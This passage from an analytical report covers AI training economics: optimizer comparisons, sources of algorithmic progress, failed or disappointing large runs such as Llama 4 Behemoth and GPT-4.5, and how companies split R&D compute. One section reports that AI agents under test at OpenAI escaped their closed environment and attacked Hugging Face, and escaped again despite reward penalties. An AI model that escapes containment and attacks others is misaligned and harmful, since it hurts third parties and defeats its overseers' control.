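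Other researchers dispute the decline. Muon belongs to a family of optimizers that treat a layer's weights as a matrix instead of adjusting each number separately. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) reports that this family keeps its advantage in larger models if the learning rate and weight decay are scaled suitably. Wen's team took its settings for the largest models from fitted formulas, and it describes checking them with a full search at that size only for AdamW. So Muon's gain may have shrunk because the optimizer helps less at scale, or because its settings were further from the best. Moonshot was confident enough in a version of Muon to train its Kimi K2 model with it.

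Developers can't save much compute by stopping these comparisons early. The learning rate normally falls towards the end of a run, and Wen's team found that the ranking of optimizers can change during that phase. Ajroldi and colleagues used about 79% of their compute on this phase because they had to repeat it for every training length they wanted to compare.

### Why published gains are too large

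The optimizer comparison shows that a badly tuned baseline can make a new method look better than it is. If the baseline runs at half its potential, a carefully tuned method that is no better will appear twice as fast. Controlled replications can instead underrate new methods. Both large tests of transformer changes kept most hyperparameters fixed at values that suited the baseline, so some ideas may have failed because they needed different settings. The true success rate probably lies between what the original papers suggest and what the replications found.

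Failures also tend to go unpublished. Suppose researchers test 100 ideas, of which ten help. If their tests detect 80% of the real improvements and mistake 5% of the useless ideas for improvements, they will find eight real successes and four or five false ones. If they publish only these, readers will see about a dozen ideas that all seem to work, although more than a third of them don't, and won't see that only one in ten of the ideas tested does.

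Selection also inflates real gains. In the Tencent experiments, the difference between two single runs of the same recipe would have a standard deviation of about 0.3 points. Suppose many teams test an idea that truly adds 0.3 points, and only those that measure a gain above 0.5 publish. The published gains will average about 0.7, more than twice the true value.

Gains measured separately do not simply multiply when changes are combined. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) measured the compute multipliers of several well-known changes one at a time. The product of these multipliers was 21.7×, but using all the changes in one model gave a gain of 7.9×. Some changes apparently solve the same problem, so each adds less when combined with the others.

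If other improvements overlap to the same degree, each is worth about a third less on a logarithmic scale. Three 1.2× improvements would then make the $270 million run as good as a $390 million run with the old recipe, rather than the $470 million calculated earlier. Matching a single 10× improvement would take about nineteen 1.2× improvements instead of thirteen.

### Where the large gains came from

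Gundlach's team wanted to explain an earlier estimate that better algorithms made language models about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Most of the changes they tested contributed less than 1.5× each, and a handful contributed about 2×. Even with generous allowances for better data and other things they had not tested, the total was less than 100× at small scale.

They found that most of the missing gain came from changes whose benefit grows with compute. Suppose that, as compute C increases, the part of the loss above the floor falls as 1/C^0.08 with an old design and as 1/C^0.10 with a new one. The compute multiplier then grows in proportion to C^(0.10/0.08 − 1), or C^0.25, so every tenfold increase in compute raises it by a factor of about 1.8. An advantage of 1.5× at 10^18 FLOP would become 150× at 10^26 FLOP, whereas an improvement whose benefit doesn't depend on compute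 would stay at 1.5×.

This is the study behind the comparison of the transformer with the older LSTM in the first section. Extrapolated to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical budget for notable models in 2023, its results give a total gain of about 3,360×:

| Source of the gain | Compute multiplier | Share of the total on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| Switch from the LSTM to the transformer | 352× | 72% |
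| Better balance between model size and data | 3.7× | 16% |
| Everything else in the reconstruction | 2.6× | 12% |

The exact multipliers depend heavily on the LSTM's exponent, which comes from models with at most about 20 million parameters. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap between the exponents by 25% either way, the two largest changes still accounted for most of the total. A better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap further. They point out that researchers long thought SGD, an older optimizer, was much worse than Adam for transformers, until better settings removed most of the difference.

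The gain from rebalancing model size and data came from correcting a mistake. In 2020, OpenAI researchers concluded from small models that developers should spend most of their extra compute on larger models rather than more data. DeepMind's Chinchilla work showed in 2022 that model size and data should grow together. Later researchers traced the error partly to the small size of the original models and to a training setting that should have changed with scale. So one of the two largest gains in the reconstruction came from better tuning, and it looks large partly because the previous practice was poor.

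The study left out experiments on data, which may have mattered more than changes to the model. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, compared the improvement from switching GPT-2's design to that of a modern open model with the improvement from switching a 2019 dataset to a 2025 one, and found that the data contributed more. They call it naive to conclude that model design hardly mattered, but Epoch AI also thinks better data may account for most of the progress in software. Gains from data seem to be uneven too. Gundlach's team cites a claimed 10× gain from one dataset, while most older web datasets in the same comparison were within a factor of three of one another.

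These findings mean that a smooth curve of "algorithmic progress" could come from one lucky discovery followed by years of predictable spending. Gundlach's team calculates that if a developer trained the same kind of transformer every year with a growing budget, its compute multiplier would rise by about 63% a year when measured against the LSTM, but not at all when measured against an ordinary transformer.

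### Thin or heavy tails?

Gains from routine improvements to the transformer appear thin-tailed. Most are less than 1.5×, the best are around 2×, and larger claimed gains tend to shrink when retested fairly. A company that tests many such ideas can expect fairly steady progress, even though most of its experiments fail.

Over a decade, the distribution of gains looks heavy-tailed. At 2023 budgets, the transformer was worth about eight and a half doublings of compute, while the best routine changes were worth about one. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, may be another outlier. Gundlach's team cites an estimate that the move to them was worth about a 10× increase in pretraining compute.

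The evidence for a heavy tail is moderate at best, because it rests on very few discoveries and a long extrapolation. It also has known biases in both directions. Poor baselines exaggerate the largest published gains, but companies may keep their best ideas secret, and small experiments can miss ideas that help only at scale and might even make some of them look harmful.

The transformer's advantage was only about 6× at 10^15 FLOP. A company that tests each idea at a single small size could easily mistake the next such discovery for an ordinary improvement. Testing at two sizes would help tell them apart. In the example with different exponents, the exceptional idea and the ordinary one both give 1.5× at 10^18 FLOP, but at 10^19 the exceptional idea gives 2.7× while the ordinary one still gives 1.5×. The company would have to pay for a test ten times as large to see the difference, and would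 still learn the idea's full value only by scaling it up.

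## Large training runs that failed or disappointed

Suppose the company spends its $270 million on one large run and the model turns out badly. Whether this was bad luck depends on what would happen if the company ran the same recipe again. If a second run would probably succeed, the first was unlucky. If it would fail in the same way, the recipe or the code is at fault, and the first run was a gamble only if no affordable test could have revealed the fault beforehand.

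| What goes wrong | Would the same recipe succeed on a second try? | Does it support the lottery view? |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware faults interrupt the run | Yes, and the first run can usually continue | Hardly, because the total cost of many faults is predictable |
| The loss becomes unstable | Sometimes | Yes, if only some runs of the recipe become unstable |
| The code contains a hidden bug | Not until someone fixes the bug | Partly, if the bug has no visible effect in small runs |
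| The design is wrong | No | Only if small tests could not have shown the error |
| The run works, but the model falls short of expectations | It would produce much the same model | Not for runs, though it casts doubt on forecasts of usefulness |
| The company stops the run for safety | Unknown, because the training may have been going well | No |

Companies rarely disclose failed runs, so most of what outsiders know comes from leaks. A failure that wastes a year's work is more likely to leak than a run that engineers abandon after three days. The known cases are therefore useful for learning how runs fail, but not for estimating how often they do.

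### Interruptions and unstable loss

Meta's 2024 paper on its Llama 3 models gives unusually full figures for hardware faults. Over 54 days, the run for the largest model, which used 16,384 chips, had 419 unexpected interruptions, or about one every three hours. Meta still kept the chips doing useful work more than 90% of the time. Its software regularly saved checkpoints, copies of the model and its training state from which a run can resume.

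Although individual faults are random, their total is fairly predictable. If faults are independent, a run with an expected total of 419 will have between about 400 and 440 roughly two times out of three. Suppose such faults cost the $270 million run a tenth of its budget, or $27 million. Chance would typically change that figure by only about $1.3 million.

Unstable loss used to be a bigger worry. In 2022, Meta published the logbook of OPT-175B, its attempt to build an open equivalent of GPT-3. The team used 992 chips for about two months, restarted the run by hand at least 35 times and replaced more than 100 machines. When the loss shot up, they returned to an earlier checkpoint and continued with a lower learning rate. They also tried another optimizer mid-run, then switched back. Despite these problems, the finished model roughly matched GPT-3 on standard tests.

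Later developers have reported much more stable runs. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens in 2024 without returning to an earlier checkpoint or having a loss spike it couldn't recover from. Moonshot trained Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens in 2025 with no loss spikes. In smaller runs, Moonshot had found that the Muon optimizer made some attention scores grow out of control, so it added a rule to limit them. This kind of instability is a design problem that developers can find and fix before the large run.

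But these reports describe runs that worked, and neither run was among the largest of its time. Each used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article from the news site Transformer, cites leaked data suggesting that the training took about 25,000 A100 chips and 90 to 100 days. At a third of the chips' peak speed, that is about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, six or seven times as much as either of the other runs.

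### Bugs that leave the run going

Unlike a crash, a subtle bug can go unnoticed for weeks while the model learns less than it should. Dwarkesh Patel's *Notes on pretraining parallelisms and failed training runs* (May 2026) repeats hearsay about such a bug in GPT-4, from a conversation with someone he doesn't name. The original training was apparently slow because the chips added up their results in FP16, a number format too imprecise for the job.

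During training, each chip calculates adjustments to the model from its own share of the text, and the chips then add these adjustments together. FP16 stores each number in 16 bits, and the gaps between the numbers it can represent widen as the numbers grow. The gap is about 0.001 for numbers between 1 and 2, but it grows to 1 for numbers between 1,024 and 2,048, and to 2 for numbers between 2,048 and 4,096.

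Now suppose a computer adds 1 to a running total ten thousand times in FP16. The total is correct up to 2,048. The next addition should give 2,049, but FP16 can't represent that number, so the computer rounds it back to 2,048. The same thing happens with every later addition, so the total ends at 2,048 instead of 10,000. (In Dwarkesh Patel's version of the example, the total sticks at 1,024, but FP16 can represent every whole number up to 2,048.) Small additions can be lost even sooner. If the total is 1 and the computer adds 0.0004, the result rounds back to 1. Ten thousand such additions should raise the total to 5, but they leave it at 1. Random rounding errors would mostly cancel, but these all make the total too small, so they add up.

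Small tests can easily miss a bug like this. A sum of a thousand ones is exact in FP16, so a test on a tenth as many chips might show nothing wrong.

Rare faults are hard to catch for a similar reason. In a recorded conversation in April 2025, OpenAI staff described a crash in the GPT-4.5 run that occurred only once every hundred or every thousand steps, which made it easy to dismiss. Weights & Biases, which makes software for tracking training runs, identifies the cause as a problem with torch.sum, a standard function for adding numbers. OpenAI mostly ran its own code for such operations and used standard functions only in unusual cases. Suppose a fault occurs once every 1,000 steps on 10,000 chips and is equally likely on each chip. A test on 100 chips lasting 10,000 steps would have only about a 10% chance of triggering it.

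Engineers can use scaling laws to detect a bug without knowing its cause. If the large run's loss stays well above the curve they fitted to small runs, something is probably wrong. This check fails if the same bug harms the small runs equally, because the curve then already includes its effect. GPT-4's final loss was close to OpenAI's forecast, so if the summation bug existed, the company probably fixed it before it did lasting harm.

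### Llama 4 Behemoth

Meta announced Behemoth in April 2025 as the largest of its Llama 4 models, but did not release it with the two smaller ones, Maverick and Scout. In *Meta Superintelligence*, Dylan Patel, Ontiveros and Zhou (2025) of SemiAnalysis, a firm that researches the chip and AI industries, give the most detailed public diagnosis. They call Behemoth a failed run and say they believe the causes were its attention design, routing and data, and the way Meta ran its experiments. Meta has not published an account to compare with theirs.

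Attention is the part of a transformer that lets each token draw on earlier ones. In a text of 80,000 tokens, full attention compares about 3.2 billion pairs of tokens, and doubling the text's length quadruples that number. Chunked attention divides the text into blocks and lets each token draw only on earlier tokens in its own block. With blocks of 8,000 tokens, the number of pairs falls to about 320 million. But the first token of each block has no earlier tokens to draw on, while the last has almost 8,000. A common alternative, sliding-window attention, lets every token reach the same distance back.

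Behemoth also had some layers with full attention, but Patel and colleagues don't think these layers were enough. A reasoning model writes out long chains of thought, and when one runs past the end of a block, the model can lose track of earlier steps. Patel and colleagues believe Meta missed this problem partly because it lacked proper tests on long texts.

The routing problem concerns models that use only some of their parameters on each token. Such a model contains many sub-networks, called experts, and a router decides which of them process which tokens. With token choice, each token goes to the K experts that suit it best. Popular experts may then get too many tokens and others too few. With expert choice, each expert takes the N tokens that suit it best, so all experts do equal work. To keep the total work the same,

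N = K × T / E

where T is the number of tokens and E the number of experts. With 128,000 tokens, 16 experts and one expert per token on average, each expert takes 8,000 tokens.

Expert choice uses chips efficiently in training but causes trouble when the model writes. Suppose an expert takes the two highest-scoring of four tokens, whose scores in order are 0.6, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.2. It takes the first and third. If the third had scored 0.1, it would have taken the first and second. How the model processes the second token in training therefore depends on the third, but when the model is writing, it has to process the second before the third exists. An expert also has far fewer tokens to choose from during writing, perhaps one from each conversation the computer is handling.

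For these reasons, developers who start with expert choice usually finish with token choice. Meta switched partway through the run. According to Patel and colleagues, this left the model clearly worse than one trained with token choice throughout. In his notes, Dwarkesh Patel mentions a rumour that expert choice explains why Llama 4 was underwhelming, though he says he doesn't fully understand why such a small difference between training and use should matter so much. The rumour may come from the SemiAnalysis article, so it adds little support.

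Meta also switched data sources during the run, from public collections such as Common Crawl to pages from its own web crawler. The new data was potentially better, but the team struggled to clean it and remove duplicates because they had not tested those steps at that scale. Finally, rival groups within the team favoured different designs, nobody settled the dispute, and some choices went into the model without proper ablations.

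If this diagnosis is right, a second run of the same recipe would have failed too, so bad luck doesn't explain Behemoth's failure. Cheaper tests could probably have caught most of the errors. Before the run, Meta could have compared routing methods in a smaller model and tried its cleaning software on a large sample. The case shows that a large budget doesn't guarantee a good model, but it is consistent with the milestone view if that view applies only to developers who do these checks.

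### GPT-4.5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5, which it called Orion internally, in February 2025. By the company's convention, a whole version number stands for a hundredfold increase in compute, so the half step from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 stands for about tenfold. No single cluster had enough chips for the run, so OpenAI had to spread it over several. Training was so slow at first that it was expected to take something like two years, but engineers fixed the worst problems while the run continued. In a recorded conversation, one staff member guessed that when the run looked really bad, it turned out to be fine about half the time.

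OpenAI also had trouble measuring the model's progress. As with GPT-4, it preferred to test the model by its loss on the company's internal code. Patel and colleagues report that the model seemed to be generalising unusually well, until the team realised mid-run that some of this code was copied from public sources and that the model had memorised those parts.

A little copied text can distort the measurement considerably. Suppose 5% of the test code is copied from the training data. As models grow, the loss on new code falls from 1.00 to 0.97, while the loss on the copies falls from 0.80 to 0.10 because larger models memorise more. The average loss falls from 0.990 to 0.927, about twice the improvement on new code. A developer who trusted this figure would expect too much from the next increase in compute.

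People still disagree about whether GPT-4.5 was a failure. Fortune (2025) reported that it cost customers 15 to 30 times as much as the older GPT-4o, and that OpenAI was unsure whether to keep offering it to developers. OpenAI's technical paper stated that GPT-4.5 was "not a frontier model", but the company deleted that line within hours. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer he believed OpenAI had found GPT-4.5 worse at programming than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller Anthropic model, and regarded this as a big disaster.

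Defenders of GPT-4.5 argue that it landed about where the trend predicted. According to *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 Goes Big*, it scored 38% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, against 30.7% for GPT-4o. Many people expected an advance like that from GPT-3 to GPT-4, which took far more than a tenfold increase in compute. They also compared GPT-4.5 with reasoning models, which had received a great deal of reinforcement learning. In December 2024, before the release, *Scaling Laws* (Patel, Nishball and colleagues, 2024) rejected the story that Orion, as GPT-4.5 was then known, was a failure. OpenAI's staff described the model's loss as predictable, though they published no forecast for outsiders to check.

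The two sides are mostly judging different things. The training run appears to have worked, and repeating it would presumably have produced a similar model at a similar price. But the model disappointed as a product, largely because reasoning models offered comparable gains for a tiny fraction of the cost. A company planning a very large run can forecast the training loss, but it can't be sure whether someone else will have a lucky idea for a cheaper method before the run ends. Such an idea can make the run a poor investment even if training goes exactly as predicted.

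### Gaps between releases

Outsiders often infer failures from models that don't appear. Patel, Xie and Nishball wrote in *TPUv7* (November 2025) that OpenAI's last successful full-scale pretraining run for a "broadly deployed" frontier model was the one behind GPT-4o, released in May 2024. This is weak evidence of a string of failed runs, because "broadly deployed" excludes GPT-4.5, which OpenAI completed and released at a price few customers would pay. The claim is also part of an argument for the quality of Google's chips, and the article gives no details of any failed run at OpenAI.

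A shortage of chips could explain the same gap. According to an estimate made for Transformer, OpenAI had about 500,000 chips at the start of 2025, and a run of 10^27 FLOP, which Transformer puts at a hundred times GPT-4's scale, would need at least 200,000 of them and probably more. Such a run could occupy about half of OpenAI's chips for three months, while the company also needed chips for customers and experiments. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5, released in the summer of 2025, used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5; OpenAI may have had better uses for its chips.

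The gap ended in April 2026 with GPT-5.5, a model for complex tasks with little human direction. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5*, OpenAI had not fully retrained its underlying model since GPT-4.5. In SemiAnalysis's *The Coding Assistant Breakdown*, Kan, Nanos and Kruse (2026) judged GPT-5.5 materially better than all other models at some tasks. Later in 2026, OpenAI released a still stronger model, which its *GPT-6 Astra* attributes partly to "big bets" in pretraining. That model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics. These releases don't show how many runs OpenAI abandoned in between, but they are strong evidence against the idea that pretraining had stopped working.

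People also took Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Opus for a failure because it was never released. Patel and colleagues reported that Anthropic had finished training it and that it performed as well as its scale suggested. By their account, Anthropic then used it to produce training data and judge answers for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which improved a great deal and was much cheaper to run for customers. They gave no test scores. A company can always say it chose to keep a failed model for internal use, and rivals can call a model a failure when the company did choose to hold it back.

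xAI did release Grok 4, but there are doubts about whether it was worth the money. Transformer reports that xAI pretrained it on more data than any earlier model, yet observers did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University thinks xAI tried to "brute force" a result without the improvements its rivals had made to their training methods. If so, the outcome was foreseeable. But estimates of Grok 4's training compute range from about 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP, so it's hard to say how far the model fell below any trend.

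### What a company can salvage

A failed run is seldom a total loss. If a $270 million run breaks down at 60% and the company has a good checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) from 50%, it loses a tenth of the run, or $27 million. Checkpoints are little help against a design error present from the start, because every checkpoint contains it. They are also less useful against a hidden bug, since engineers first have to work out when the damage began.

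The company can also use a flawed large model to train smaller ones. In distillation, the small model learns to match the probabilities that the large model gives to every possible next token, for example 70% to one, 20% to another and 5% to a third. These probabilities provide much more information per token than ordinary text, which shows only which token came next. Meta distilled Behemoth into Maverick and Scout, which avoided some of Behemoth's design flaws. Patel and colleagues say that the smaller models were still limited by Behemoth and were not the best of their size.

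Data, tests and working methods also remain useful after a failed or disappointing run. After the GPT-4.5 run, OpenAI could have retrained GPT-4 with far fewer people and greater stability, according to Weights & Biases.

The cost of failures depends heavily on how soon the company notices them. Suppose each attempt has an independent one-in-three chance of a fatal fault, and nothing can be salvaged from a failed attempt. On average, the company will have one failed attempt for every two successes. If it discovers each fault a tenth of the way through, a model whose successful run costs $270 million will cost $283.5 million on average, including the failures. If it discovers faults only at the end, the average is $405 million. So large runs could fail quite often and still have a fairly predictable cost, as long as the company discovers the faults early.

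### Runs that OpenAI stopped for safety

OpenAI halted training twice in 2026 over security concerns. In July, AI agents it was testing escaped from their closed environment and attacked the company Hugging Face. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release, while staff strengthened security and monitoring. As of 18 August, OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. ABC News reported in *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) that the company had also paused some testing of Astra after internal assessments showed significant advances in programming and cybersecurity.

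The second pause followed another escape on 20 September. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI would not resume training until it had confirmed a fix and done more adversarial testing. *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), from the Chinese newspaper 北京商报 (Beijing Business Today), reports that the escape happened even though the run's rewards already penalised such behaviour. It says OpenAI will not resume that run and plans to start a new one with more measures to keep the model to its task.

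The concern in both pauses was that the models had become too capable for the safeguards around them, not that they were learning badly, so a count of failed runs should leave these out. But the pauses do make the full cost of a model harder to estimate. OpenAI can budget for its new monitoring, which it says adds roughly 20% to the inference compute it monitors. It can't easily budget for abandoning a run because of the model's behavior, which scaling laws for loss don't predict.

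### Do the causes run out?

If large training runs fail from only a few causes, developers will eventually fix them all and such runs will become routine. Dwarkesh Patel compares this to the hope that ageing kills people in about five ways, so curing five diseases would nearly solve ageing. The person he spoke to instead expected new problems to keep appearing at each new scale, and pointed out that low-precision arithmetic alone can go wrong in many ways.

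Some evidence supports the view that large training runs fail for a small number of reasons. Several of the rumoured failures share a mechanism. Gemini 2 Pro, for example, apparently suffered from token dropping, in which an expert that receives too many tokens drops those with the lowest routing scores. A later token can then displace an earlier one, which is also the flaw in expert-choice routing. The stable training runs at DeepSeek and Moonshot also suggest that developers can control the known kinds of instability.

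On the other hand, some faults depend on scale, like the sum that is exact for a thousand chips and badly wrong for ten thousand. New training methods also bring new faults. In reinforcement learning, one program generates the model's attempts and another trains the model on them. If the two programs round numbers slightly differently, the model learns from attempts that don't quite match its own behavior. The same discrepancy does no harm when the model is only answering customers.

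Improvements to the training recipe carry a similar risk, because each may add a small bias that nobody detects when testing that improvement alone. If a company combines 20 changes and each has a 5% chance of hiding a fault, there is a 64% chance that at least one does. Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, said that the GPT-4.5 run was at the edge of what the company's systems could handle, and that another tenfold increase would need better ways to survive faults.

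Both answers may be right, for different companies. A developer training at a scale that others reached two years ago faces mostly known problems and can copy public fixes. The developer with the largest run is the first to face any problems that appear only at that scale, and it has the most money at stake.

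## How companies divide their research compute

Companies rarely disclose failed runs, but their accounts offer another way to estimate how much money goes into work that never becomes a product. Denain and Wu compared three developers' spending on R&D compute with the estimated cost of the final training runs behind their released models:

| Company | Period | R&D compute spending | Share for final runs | Implied cost of final runs |
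|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | about $5 billion | 9.6% | about $480 million |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | about $32 million |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | about $27 million |

OpenAI and two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai (also called Zhipu AI), each devoted less than half of their spending on research compute to final training runs, even though OpenAI spent more than twenty times as much as either of the others.

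### How Epoch AI made the estimates

MiniMax and Z.ai listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, and their listing documents state what they spent on R&D compute. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of the final training runs by converting estimates of each model's training compute from FLOP to dollars with the formula described earlier. Developers pay for a model's compute some months before releasing it, so Denain and Wu matched each period's spending to the models released one quarter later. For example, they matched MiniMax's spending from October 2024 to September 2025 to the models it released in 2025.

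Nobody outside the companies knows exactly what they paid for chips or how efficiently they used them, so Denain and Wu repeated the calculation 50,000 times with random values from plausible ranges. Each repetition used the same price and efficiency for every model, so errors don't average out across models. If chips cost twice as much as assumed, every final run cost twice as much, and the share doubles. If Z.ai's 12.3% corresponds to the middle of both ranges, the cheapest combination ($1.50 an hour and 35% of peak speed) would lower it to about 6%, and the most expensive ($3 and 15%) would raise it to about 27%. Either result would require two unlikely values at once.

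Epoch AI based its OpenAI figure on press reports of leaked investor documents, which listed $3 billion for training compute in 2024 and $1 billion for research compute. The $1 billion was one year's share of a cost that OpenAI's accounts spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI guessed two years, which gives $2 billion for research compute and $5 billion in total. With four years, the total would be $7 billion and the share for final runs about 7%. The documents date from September 2024, so the last quarter is a projection.

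GPT-4.5 probably accounted for most of what OpenAI spent on final training runs. Epoch AI estimates that the run used 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip per hour. With 60,000 chips, 120 days and a rate of $2, it would have cost about $350 million. Using the low end of all three ranges gives $130 million, and using the high end gives nearly $1.2 billion.

### Problems with the percentages

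A single video model, Hailuo 02, accounts for much of MiniMax's share. Denain and Wu estimate that its final run cost $18 million, with a 90% range of $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo family, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2%, about the same as Z.ai's. That figure understates the share for MiniMax's other models, because the total still includes the experiments behind Hailuo. If those experiments took a third of MiniMax's R&D compute, roughly Hailuo's share of revenue, the share for the other models would be about 18%.

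The totals are uncertain too. In a separate breakdown of company spending, Epoch AI puts MiniMax's R&D compute spending at $142 million for the first nine months of 2025 and Z.ai's at $183 million for the first half. If both that breakdown and the table above were right, MiniMax would have spent nothing in late 2024, so the two analyses probably count costs or periods differently. If the companies spent at the breakdown's higher rates all year, final runs took about 17% of R&D compute spending at MiniMax and 7% at Z.ai. Z.ai's total also leaves out hardware it owns, and including that hardware would lower the share for final runs further.

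These are also shares of spending, not of FLOP. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, because researchers wait between runs, fix bugs and restart failed jobs. If OpenAI's experiments performed half as many operations per dollar as its final runs, the final runs would account for 9.6% of the spending but about 17.5% of the FLOP.

The price of a chip-hour can also differ within one company. According to Anthropic's amended prospectus for its stock-market listing, compute under short-term commitments "currently costs significantly more" than compute under multi-year ones (quoted in Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). If a company that spends 10% of its research compute budget on final runs moves all its experiments to chips that cost 50% more, the final-run share falls to about 7%, even though the company is doing the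 same work.

None of these corrections would plausibly raise the final runs' share of R&D spending above half. The finding that they take a minority is therefore much more certain than any of the three percentages.

### What the rest of the money bought

Two developers can spend the same share of their R&D compute budgets on the final run and use the rest very differently. Suppose a developer spends $2.7 billion on R&D compute in a year, of which $270 million, or 10%, goes to the final run. The other $2.43 billion could pay for 9,000 small experiments at $270,000 each, nearly all of them failures, or for nine full-size runs that all go wrong. It could also pay for a planned series of tests at increasing sizes and for generating training data, with hardly anything wasted.

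Devoting a large share of compute to experiments fits both the lottery view and the milestone view. OpenAI's accounting categories don't help much in telling the two apart. The company classed $3 billion as compute for training models, about six times the estimated cost of its final runs, and outsiders don't know how it separated training from research.

The next model alone probably can't justify such a large share for research. Let x be the fraction of the budget that goes to research, and suppose research makes the final run more efficient in proportion to x^γ. The company then wants to maximise

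x^γ × (1 − x), which is largest at x = γ / (1 + γ)

If doubling research compute doubled the final run's efficiency (γ = 1), the company should spend half its budget on research. To justify 90%, γ would have to be 9, so doubling research compute would make the final run 512 times as efficient. No gain in the ablation studies comes close to that. Companies presumably have other reasons to spend so much on research. For example, a good recipe also helps later models, and a bigger final model takes longer to train and costs more to run for customers.

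To tell the two views apart, outsiders would first need to know how much R&D compute, in both FLOP and dollars, went to final runs, abandoned large runs, unreleased models, data generation and experiments. They would also need to know the number of experiments and the size of each.

The size of each gain matters as well as the number of failures. For example, two companies could each run 100 experiments and adopt ten of the changes they tested. At the first, each of the ten improves efficiency by 1.2×. At the second, nine improve it by 1.02× and one by 5.2×. If the gains multiply, both companies end up about 6.2 times as efficient, with 90 failures each, but nearly all of the second company's improvement comes from one change. It would be most useful if companies recorded, before each large experiment, what they expected and how much they planned to spend. Under the milestone view, results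 and spending should mostly be close to plan.

### Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5

GPT-5, released in August 2025, broke OpenAI's pattern of increasing training compute a hundredfold with each full generation. It very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), there was a way to improve models with less compute.

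Until about September 2024, developers typically used 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training, the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow it. Epoch AI illustrates this by supposing that GPT-4.5 cost $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train. The new techniques behind reasoning models made tripling post-training compute at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute. In this example, tripling post-training would add $4 million to the cost, compared with $400 million for tripling pretraining. Epoch AI estimates that a developer using these techniques could match the old performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining compute, for a total of about $22 million, though the saving depends on the benchmark.

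OpenAI could in principle have applied the same techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time, the experiment compute and enough good training tasks. Tests on a larger model are slower and more expensive, and OpenAI was under pressure because Anthropic's models had been consistently better at programming.

Although the final run became cheaper, total development spending probably didn't fall. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's spending on R&D compute at about $9 billion in 2025, based on press projections, up from $5 billion in 2024. The share spent on final runs can therefore fall because of a successful discovery, and not necessarily because more experiments failed. The share can also depend on what counts as a final run. If a company trains a $200 million model only to generate data for a $20 million one and releases just the smaller model, an outsider would count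 only $20 million as final-run spending.

The saving was also temporary. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could scale up this kind of post-training tenfold every four months. At that pace, spending of $2 million would reach $200 million in eight months, and tripling it would no longer be cheap. Epoch AI therefore expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI later said that "big bets" in pretraining contributed to GPT-6 Astra, which fits that forecast but doesn't show how much compute the model used.

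### Do followers need less exploration?

A company behind the frontier can learn from the leaders which ideas work, so it should be able to skip many failed experiments. Denain and Wu reasoned that followers would therefore spend a larger share of their R&D compute on final runs. MiniMax's share of 22.6% fits this prediction, while Z.ai's 12.3% barely does. MiniMax may also have had unusual help, since Anthropic accused it of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to train its own models. But MiniMax's share is no longer higher than Z.ai's when the video models are excluded, and Denain and Wu call the evidence inconclusive.

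The final run's share of spending is a poor test of whether copying reduces the need for exploration. Suppose a leader spends $900 million on experiments and $100 million on a final run. A follower copies its methods, spends only $90 million on experiments, and trains a smaller model for $10 million. The follower has spent 90% less on experiments, yet its final run is still 10% of its total, the same share as the leader's. In absolute terms, OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion outside final runs, roughly 40 times as much as MiniMax and 24 times as much as Z.ai. But MiniMax and Z.ai also produced weaker models, so the difference doesn't measure what copying saved. Measuring that would require comparing how much each company spent on experiments to reach the same level of ability.

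Individual cases suggest that copying can save a lot of compute. After OpenAI announced its first reasoning model, o1, several companies built their own within months. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's R1 took 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, compared with a speculative estimate of 4 × 10^25 for o1. A company can also train its model directly on a stronger model's answers. After training on about 800,000 examples from R1, a model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% on the AIME mathematics contest, not far below R1's 79.8%. A model with 1.5 billion parameters trained on the same examples scored 28.9%.

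Epoch AI guesses that training on rivals' outputs shrinks a tenfold compute gap several-fold but doesn't close it. Leaders can also copy followers, especially those that publish their models. Even a company that understood a new idea the day it was released might need three months to train a model with it.

Followers such as MiniMax and Z.ai keep spending on experiments, which is weak evidence that experiments mainly check whether a recipe works with a company's own code, data and chips. A follower has to repeat those checks. If experiments were mainly a way to find good ideas by luck, a follower could wait for the leader's successful ideas and skip most of the experiments. The evidence is weak because leaders keep many of their best ideas secret, and followers also look for new ideas of their own.

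### Newer figures and what larger budgets buy

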